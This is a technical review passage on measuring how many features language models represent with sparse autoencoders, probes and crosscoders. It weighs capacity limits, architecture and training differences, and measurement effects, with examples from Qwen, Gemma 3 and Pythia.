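In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to store which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage. In a network of width 200, words formed clusters by topic or type, such as sports, verbs and names. The clusters weakened at width 800 but returned when the researchers added weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum would be about 10,000 if every word had a direction of length 1, but would only equal the width if the arrangement were based entirely on shared directions. The width, the number of parameters and the data were the same with and without weight decay, so the training rule alone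 changed the arrangement.

The names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. No two months were at right angles, but a linear readout still recovered 98 percent of their variance. The network relied on context to reconstruct other words. It could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but in 81 percent of the passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. A negative bias and the ReLU usually kept the network from outputting "Beatles" for similar passages without the word.

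The activation function also changes how a model arranges its features. Prieto and colleagues gave small networks 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle. A network with a linear readout arranged the features according to these correlations at every width below 12, but one with a ReLU did so only up to a width of 5. At widths from 6 to 10, the ReLU network placed features in opposite pairs, as in h = A − B.

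Sharing directions can reduce how many features a network stores separately. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks put correlated features at right angles when there was room, placed them close together when there was less, and finally merged them into one direction. No autoencoder can separate features once they have merged.

A neat arrangement of features also doesn't prove that the network stores each one well. Prieto and colleagues examined 10,000 words in one network of width 800. At a reconstruction-quality threshold of 0.5, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout, and the remaining 5,405 were in neither group. Even words with less than 30 percent of their variance recovered were still placed near related words. An autoencoder might therefore find a clean latent for medicine in a model that can't reliably distinguish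 individual medical terms.

Circles and clusters can also have causes other than limited room. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict where one American city lies relative to another, using training pairs in which the cities were uncorrelated. The network learned a map of the country because the task required coordinates. When they kept only the directions for those coordinates and replaced the rest of the activation with its average, accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 percent.

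### Two training runs can differ by a rotation

Since the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, two training runs can learn similar features in different coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested how much of the difference between runs this explains, using a two-layer transformer trained on nested brackets and nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m.

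An autoencoder trained on one Pythia run did poorly on the others. Its average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. A negative value means it did worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned each pair of runs. With the runs aligned, the same autoencoder's explained variance was 0.85 to 0.99. The rotations looked statistically random.

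Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the runs learned the same features, though. In the bracket model, the autoencoder also explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It could therefore reconstruct another run well even if the two runs' activations shared only their mean and covariance.

A stricter test is whether the same latents fire on the same tokens. Before the rotation, at most 8 percent of the latents in Pythia had a correlation above 0.5 between runs. Afterwards, 15 to 51 percent did, depending on the layer. The rotation accounts for a large part of the difference, but in most layers at least half of the latents still had no close match in this test.

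Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Autoencoders trained separately on each Pythia run had decoder directions that matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, without any alignment. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, a random rotation should reduce the typical best match to below 0.2. This may be because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, in which case the matching directions would be weak evidence about the models' features.

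Latents from two separately trained models can point in unrelated directions even if they represent the same features, so researchers comparing the dictionaries need to align the models first or compare which inputs make the latents fire. Autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same model don't have this problem, because they share that model's coordinates.

An exact rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it changes neither the number of features nor their interference, but it can't map between models of different widths. McCann cites work by Chen and colleagues that uses affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) to transfer dictionaries from small models to larger ones. Such a map can stretch or merge directions, so a good fit would not show that both models have the same number of features.

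### Changes in place and changes in number

Some effects only move features to other neurons, directions or layers, while others can also change how many features the model stores.

| Cause | Where features sit | How many features the model stores |
|---|---|---|
| Chance collisions at the start of training | Two features share a neuron | Almost no change if they rarely occur together |
| Rotation between runs | Every direction changes | No change |
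| More depth, less width | Features may spread over more layers | Fewer may fit in each layer; effect on the total unclear |
| Sparse weights | Each feature uses fewer coordinates | Probably fewer at equal width |
| Mixture of experts | Experts divide the features | Fewer in toy models with equal total parameters |
| Weight decay | Related features move together | Can fall if features merge or disappear |
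| ReLU instead of a linear readout | Features form opposite pairs | More can be read accurately if they are sparse |

Most of the evidence that design changes the number of features comes from toy networks, whose features researchers know in advance. Experiments on language models measured neurons, circuits or reconstruction. They show that design affects how easily people can interpret a model's parts, but not how much it changes the number of features a sparse autoencoder finds.

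### Is width not a design choice too?

Someone could object that capacity and design can't be separated, because developers choose a model's width just as they choose its activation function. A narrow model with few features would then be an example of both a capacity limit and a design choice.

The two explanations still predict different results when width is held fixed. If a model already fully uses the capacity budget that Scherlis and colleagues describe, a new training rule can give one feature a larger share only by taking it from others, and only a wider model would relieve the shortage. If the design limits the number of clean features, a different design should produce more of them at the same width, as in the router experiment, where the number rose by 44 percent without added capacity.

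The objection is partly right, because how many features fit into a layer depends on how later layers read them, and strong weight decay can make a network drop features it has room for. Capacity is therefore best understood as the most features any design could represent with a given width and number of parameters. The design determines how far a model falls short of that maximum, which nobody knows for a real language model.

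Models of the same width can have very different numbers of parameters with which to compute features, so holding width fixed isn't enough to make them comparable. For mixture-of-experts models, "equal size" is also ambiguous. OLMoE-1B-7B has 7 billion parameters in total but uses only about 1 billion for each token (its active parameters), so it could be compared with a dense model of either size. The choice can affect the conclusion, because a mixture-of-experts model might store fewer features than a dense model with the same total number of parameters but more than one with the same number of active parameters.

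Models from one family usually share an activation function and much of their training procedure, so these choices more plausibly explain differences between models from different developers, such as Qwen and Llama, than differences within a family. The balance between width and depth and the amount of training can still vary within a family.

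## Which tests would separate the explanations?

Suppose an autoencoder for a large model has a latent that fires on mentions of lunar eclipses, but the autoencoder for a smaller model has no similar latent. The small model may have never learned the feature, dropped it, or represented it less distinctly or in a different form. It may also represent lunar eclipses well, but its autoencoder failed to find the feature. Researchers can narrow this down by asking the small model about eclipses, training a classifier to detect mentions of them from its activations, training more autoencoders, and changing the activations to see whether the model's answers change.

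These tests support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its presence in the activation vector to an explanation of the network's computation. A classifier that detects the feature supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires an intervention.

### Does the model's behaviour show the concept?

Researchers could ask the small model to complete a sentence about the Earth's shadow covering the Moon, or to pick the right description of an eclipse from several. Using more than one kind of question would help, because a model can fail at one and succeed at another. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 objects. Qwen2-0.5B produced the right name for only 30, but for another 65 it could match the name to the right one of four descriptions.

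If the model answers correctly, the information must be somewhere in it, though perhaps not in the layer the autoencoder covers. The model could also answer correctly without a separate eclipse feature, by combining features for the Moon, shadows and astronomy. Wrong answers are weaker evidence, since a model may represent something it fails to use in its answer.

### Can a probe read the concept?

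A probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled activation vectors, in this case from passages that do and don't mention lunar eclipses. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can detect more complicated patterns.

Probes often detect concepts better than autoencoders do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The ordinary probes, some of them nonlinear, used the activation vector directly. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples. When they added autoencoder probes to the candidates, they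 picked one for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Dictionary size made little difference, and the autoencoder probes gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.64 on their French translations. It did not fire on the French phrase. Anyone looking for the concept only in French text would have concluded that this latent was unrelated to living rooms.

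In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar gap on artificial data, where they knew exactly which features were present. They placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Some features were correlated, and some could occur only with a broader one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They scored detection by F1, which is 1 if a detector catches every occurrence of a feature without false alarms. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97, so those features were readable, but the best autoencoder design reached about 0.88.

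The comparison favours probes, because researchers specify what each probe should detect. The autoencoders also had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which makes them more likely to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this shortage deliberately, since they expect any autoencoder for a real language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

Labels can also mislead a probe. In one of the datasets used by Kantamneni and colleagues, AI-written text was more likely to end in a full stop than human-written text, so a probe could do well by detecting punctuation. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text did better than a probe trained on the activation vectors.

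An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model has a separate feature for a concept. Suppose each feature in the earlier network of colours and shapes has strength 1 when present. A linear probe can check whether the readings for "blue" and "square" add up to more than 1.5. It will detect blue squares perfectly, although the network has no feature for them. A nonlinear probe can compute more, such as whether exactly one of the two is present. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the model may represent the feature in a way that no single direction captures, or the probe may have computed the concept from other features.

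The negative examples for lunar eclipses should therefore include closely related topics, such as solar eclipses and full moons. The probe should also do much worse on a copy of the model with random weights. Researchers should compare the probe's accuracy on simple and complicated passages, since a blurred feature gets harder to read as more features become active.

### Does another autoencoder find it?

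A latent's absence from one dictionary means little when training runs with different seeds find different features. Suppose each run has a one-in-three chance of finding the eclipse feature, independently of the others. Five runs would then all miss it 13 percent of the time.

A larger dictionary helps with rare concepts. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 32,768 live latents has an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 33,000 tokens. If lunar eclipses occur once in 3.3 million tokens, an even chance would take about 3.3 million latents. Training a targeted dictionary of the original size on text in which eclipses are 100 times as common may take less compute. It would also help answer whether a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data matters or only its frequency in the model's, which Templeton and colleagues left open.

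But a dictionary trained on targeted text can create the feature it is meant to find. In text full of eclipses, the Moon and shadows often appear together, so an autoencoder can represent both with one latent, which may look like an eclipse feature even if the model has none. The training text should therefore also contain many passages in which the Moon and shadows appear separately.

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for both models, so it could be used to look for the feature in each. Standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features and miss those that only one model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a version that reserves some latents for each model and the rest for shared features. This version can find candidates for missing features but can't count them, because researchers set the number of reserved latents in advance.

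### Does the model use it?

After using a probe or an autoencoder to find a direction for lunar eclipses, researchers can add it to the residual stream and check whether the model starts writing about eclipses. They can also remove the direction and check whether the model gets worse at answering questions about eclipses. A third method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another.

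The measured effect depends heavily on the choice of control. Cárdenas Piepereit copied activations from an object's description into a prompt that asked for a name, and measured how much more likely the correct name became. Halfway through the models, copying the activations for every token of the right description beat copying those of an unrelated description by 6.8 to 16.6 nats, depending on the model and the kind of description. It beat copying those of a closely related object's description by only 0.8 to 3.9 nats. Three quarters of the way through Phi-3-mini, the related description worked about as well as the right one in two of three comparisons. The activations there seemed to carry the object's category more than its identity.

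A direction for lunar eclipses should therefore change the model's answers about lunar eclipses more than a direction for solar eclipses or a random direction of the same length does. If the answers don't change, the model may not use the direction, but the researchers may also have chosen the wrong layer or made too weak a change, or other parts of the model may have compensated.

### Combining the answers

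The table shows which explanation each combination of results supports. Real results will often be less tidy.

| Behaviour | Probe | Other dictionaries | Intervention | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the concept | Linear probe works | Find it | Changes behaviour | Measurement effect: the first autoencoder missed it |
| Shows the concept | Linear probe works | Don't find it | Works along the probe's direction | Measurement effect, or overlap that autoencoders can't separate |
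| Shows the concept | Only a nonlinear probe works | Find fragments of it | No single direction works | Different arrangement, possibly due to a design choice |
| Shows it in simple passages | Gets worse as more features become active | Find it in some runs | Weak effect | Blurring due to limited width |
| Doesn't show it | Linear probe works | Find it | No effect | Information is present but apparently unused |
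| Doesn't show it | Fails at every layer | Don't find it | No direction to test | Dropped or never learned: capacity limit or training difference |

In the last case, more training can help separate the two explanations. Researchers would train the small model on additional text about eclipses, mixed with plenty of ordinary text, and then repeat the tests. If the model learns the feature and gets no worse at anything else, it had room for the feature and needed more exposure. If it learns about eclipses only by losing other features, or stops improving while a larger model trained on the same text keeps improving, a capacity limit is more likely. The ordinary text is needed because a model can also forget things that no longer appear in its training data.

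None of these tests can prove that a design choice was responsible. For that, researchers would have to train another model of the same size with a different design.

### What each explanation predicts across models

A single feature may be unusual, so the explanations should also be tested on whole models. The table shows what each explanation would predict for the feature count if it were the only cause. Too little width and too few parameters are listed as separate capacity limits.

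| Comparison | Too little width | Too few parameters | Design choice | Training difference | Measurement effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, growing dictionaries | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off | Keeps rising |
| Equal dictionaries, several model sizes | Rises with width | Rises with parameters | Changes only where the design does | Follows training, not size | Gap shrinks or disappears |
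| Equal width, different parameter counts | Equal | Higher in the larger model | Differs if the architecture does | Equal if trained alike | Equal with equal dictionaries |
| Equal parameters, different width and depth | Higher per layer in the wider model | Similar total across all layers | Features may move between layers | Equal if trained alike | Equal with equal dictionaries |
| Equal models, different training data or length | New features replace old ones | New features replace old ones | No change | More or different features | No change |
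| Synthetic data with known features | Fewer recovered in narrower spaces | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Autoencoder misses features that probes can read |

Increasing the dictionary size can distinguish a measurement effect from the other explanations, but it can't distinguish those explanations from each other. Comparing models with equal width but different parameter counts is the most useful way to tell the two capacity limits apart, because the two limits imply opposite results.

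Comparing width with depth is difficult because the residual stream carries features from layer to layer. Adding up the counts for each layer would therefore include many features several times, especially in the deeper model. Researchers would first have to identify which latents in different layers represent the same feature. A crosscoder trained on several layers at once could do part of this.

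Training differences are easiest to study when the training data is public. OLMo's developers provide tools for reconstructing the text a model saw at each training step. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses this text to study relations between a subject and an object in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. The more often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data, the more likely it was that a linear map could represent the relation. Above a certain average frequency, a good linear representation was very likely, even early in training.

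Sparse autoencoders look for linear directions, so a model that has seen too few examples of a concept could appear to lack the feature even if it has enough width. To control for this, researchers could compare checkpoints at which the two models had seen the concept equally often. That would be impossible for models whose training data is secret.

Models can also have different features because of how they were trained, regardless of their size. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* found a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives only in a Qwen model, and one for American exceptionalism only in a Llama model. Someone comparing a small Qwen model with a large Llama model could easily mistake such differences for effects of capacity.

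With synthetic data, we know which features exist. In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the width from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With k = 34 active features and width m, the estimate √(k/m) puts typical interference at about 0.36 of a feature's strength at the smallest width and 0.15 at the largest. No feature is dropped in this setup, so any loss must come from interference or from the autoencoder.

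Explained variance fell in narrower spaces for every autoencoder design except matching pursuit. It rose for matching pursuit because the autoencoder used accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstruction, even though its latents matched the true features less well. A better reconstruction in a narrow model therefore doesn't always mean that the autoencoder has found more of the model's features.

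The same method could help explain part of the 32-fold gap that Zeng and colleagues reported between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers could place the same set of artificial features in spaces of width 896 and 4,096, then train autoencoders with the original dictionary sizes and sparsity settings. Because both spaces would contain the same features, a difference in features could not explain any gap in the resulting counts.

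### Two Qwen models with the same width

*Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, allows a test at equal dictionary size. Its autoencoders for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have the same dictionary size and sparsity, but the larger model has about 18 times as many parameters. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes the larger model's architecture.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
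| Model width (m) | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Dictionary size (D) | About 32,000 | About 32,000 |
| Active latents per token (k) | 50 | 50 |
| Total parameters | 1.7 billion | 30.5 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 1.7 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Architecture | Dense | 128 experts per layer, 8 used per token |

The Qwen team trained the autoencoders on the models' residual streams, using its own pretraining data, and almost none of the autoencoders' latents are dead. Both language models are base models, so chatbot training does not complicate the comparison.

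If width limits the number of features, layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of the small model and layer 24 of the large one, should have similar feature counts. If the number of parameters limits it, the large model should have more features, and most of the extra ones should be rare. The experts could reduce this advantage if they store fewer features than a dense network with the same total number of parameters, as in the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues. It is still unknown whether that result carries over to large language models.

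Equal counts alone would not show that width is the limit. Suppose the small model represents 50,000 features in the chosen layer and the large one represents 500,000. Neither dictionary can contain more than about 32,000, so the counts could be the same despite the tenfold difference. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with larger dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* has one for the large model, with about 128,000 latents and 100 active per token, but someone would have to train its counterpart for the small model.

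Even 128,000 latents may be too few. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders with about 1 million latents on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and every latent fired at least once in 1.5 billion tokens. But a latent that fires may not represent a single feature, and these autoencoders reconstruct only what the experts add to the residual stream.

With matched dictionaries of any size, several differences between the models would remain:

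- **Experts.** The large model differs in architecture as well as in size. A dense transformer of width 2,048 would need about 600 layers to reach 30 billion parameters, so it is hardly possible to get this many parameters at this width without experts.
- **Depth.** The large model has 20 more layers in which to compute features and remove old ones. Matching layers by relative depth doesn't guarantee that they do similar work.
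- **Training.** Qwen3's pretraining data contained about 36 trillion tokens. Even if both models saw all of it, an average expert would process only a sixteenth of the tokens, because the router chooses 8 of the 128 experts each time.
- **Activation strength.** *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest activation in Qwen3-30B-A3B is 23 times smaller than in Qwen3-32B, a dense model of similar total size. The Qwen team also removed extremely long activation vectors before training the autoencoders, and these occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. A test with a fixed minimum activation could therefore favour one of the models.

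Zhuo and colleagues examine the role of the experts by splitting the activation of each latent that fires into the encoder's bias and one contribution per active expert. The split is exact because the output of a mixture-of-experts layer is a weighted sum of the active experts' outputs, and the encoder applies a linear map and a bias to it. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a latent supplied 51 percent of the positive contributions on average, although the router gave its top-ranked expert an average weight of only 23 percent. About 62 percent of the latents had exactly one expert that regularly supplied a fifth or more.

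If the large Qwen model has features that the small one lacks, the same calculation could show whether they come from a few specialized experts. But this would not prove that the features require experts, because a dense model with enough parameters might compute them too.

*Qwen-Scope* also includes a useful control, Qwen3.5-2B. This dense model has the same width as Qwen3-1.7B, a similar number of parameters, and an autoencoder of the same size and sparsity, but it belongs to a different generation. If the feature counts of these two models differ as much as those of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the number of parameters is a poor explanation for the gap in the Qwen3 pair. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also have equal width, so comparing them could show whether the result repeats. However, the larger model is again a mixture of experts, so this comparison has the same main weakness as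 the Qwen3 pair.

### A smaller experiment with experts

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of feature counts for either Qwen pair. The closest controlled experiment used much smaller models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, each with five layers. The two models used the same number of parameters per token and trained on the same data, about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. A crosscoder on the third layer found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts.

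Adding the shared features gives 22,166 features for the dense model and 19,850 for the mixture of experts, about 10 percent fewer. The mixture of experts had more parameters in total, so we would expect it to have more features if total parameters determined the count.

But the categories are loose, and many of the 3,226 "dense-only" features could be present in both models. The crosscoder gives each latent one direction per model, and a latent counts as specific to the dense model if its direction in the other model is less than about 60 percent as long as its direction in the dense model.

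The crosscoder also required some shared features to have the same direction in both models. Separately trained models can represent the same feature in unrelated directions, so this rule could push shared features into the model-specific groups. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati left interpreting the latents to future work. The experiment is a good template for separating the effect of experts from that of training data, but its counts are weak evidence about capacity.

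### Five sizes of Gemma 3

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete public collection for comparing dictionary sizes across models. It covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. At each of four relative depths (25, 50, 65 and 85 percent), every model has residual-stream dictionaries with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents. Each size comes with target sparsities of 10, 50 and 150 active latents. The researchers also trained one combination of dictionary size and sparsity with different seeds.

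This allows two of the comparisons in the table of predictions. Researchers can increase the dictionary size for each model and see whether the count levels off, and they can compare all five models at the same dictionary size. If the count for the 270-million-parameter model stopped rising at 64,000 latents while the count for the 27-billion-parameter model kept rising up to 1 million latents, a small dictionary could not explain the difference. Training the autoencoders also rescales each model's activations to the same average squared length, which makes the comparison fairer. Anyone using a minimum activation would have to apply the same scaling.

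A breakdown by frequency is more informative than the total number of features. Researchers could test the same list of concepts in every model and find the frequency at which a concept has a 50% chance of having its own latent. If the models represent the same concepts, this frequency should be similar at equal dictionary sizes. If small models drop rare features, the frequency should be higher in those models and should stop falling as their dictionaries grow.

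McDougall and colleagues have not published feature counts for the five model sizes. They report interpretability scores only for the 1-billion-parameter model, where larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and had little effect on the scores. If about the same share of latents passes an interpretability test at each dictionary size, the number that pass grows roughly in proportion to the dictionary. The scores therefore show no sign of a plateau in this model's feature count, though feature splitting could produce the same pattern.

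Comparing models in Gemma Scope 2 can't separate the effect of width from that of the number of parameters, because both grow from one model to the next. The training method also complicates the comparison, since *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Google pretrained the Gemma 3 models by distillation, so each was trained to imitate a more capable teacher.

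Distillation could affect small and large Gemma 3 models differently even if all five had the same teacher and training data. A small model might learn features from the teacher's predictions that it would not have learned from ordinary text, which would make the gap between sizes look smaller than usual. It might also use some of its limited capacity to imitate details that matter little for predicting text. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train models of the same size with and without distillation and compare their feature counts. Without that comparison, a trend across the Gemma 3 models might apply only to distilled models.

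### Why SmolLM2 and Phi-3 can't decide the question

Cárdenas Piepereit reports that two small models differ in a way that a capacity limit might explain. The experiment tested whether a model represents an object consistently even when it can't name the object. It compared the model's activations for a description with those for a paraphrase of it. The score is 1 if the correct paraphrase is the closest of 200, ½ if it is the second closest, and so on. When the model failed to name an object but could select its description, the experiment paired that object with a similar one that the model named correctly.

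| | SmolLM2-1.7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objects | 30 | 34 |
| Average score, objects not named | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Average score, objects named | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Adjusted difference (standard deviations) | −0.63 | +0.27 |
| 95 percent interval | −1.40 to 0.14 | −0.29 to 0.75 |

Representations of unnamed objects were less consistent than those of named objects in SmolLM2, but about as consistent in Phi-3-mini. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that the directions for an object and its name might overlap heavily in a small model. If the model can't produce the name, its representation of the object would then tend to be less distinct too. A larger model might be able to keep the two directions separate.

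The paper offers this only as a conjecture, and the data can't support a stronger claim. Both intervals include zero, and part of the difference in SmolLM2 was already present in the token embeddings, before the model had processed any context. The models also differ in architecture, training data and numerical precision, and Phi-3-mini ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits. A design choice, a training difference or the compression could therefore produce the same pattern as a capacity limit. Nobody measured whether the directions for objects and names actually overlap more in SmolLM2.

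Cárdenas Piepereit proposes repeating the experiment on models of several sizes from one family, for example with about 7 to 8 billion, 13 to 14 billion and 70 billion parameters. The prediction is that the deficit for unnamed objects shrinks as the models grow. Researchers should preregister this prediction and use more than one measure, because a change with size can look sudden on one measure and gradual on another.

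Using one model family would remove many of the differences between SmolLM2 and Phi-3-mini. But width, depth and the number of parameters usually grow together within a family, so a steady trend would show that size matters but not which of the three is responsible. The proposed sizes also start well above those of the models in which the difference appeared. Adding smaller members of the family and measuring the overlap between object and name directions in each model would test the conjecture more directly.
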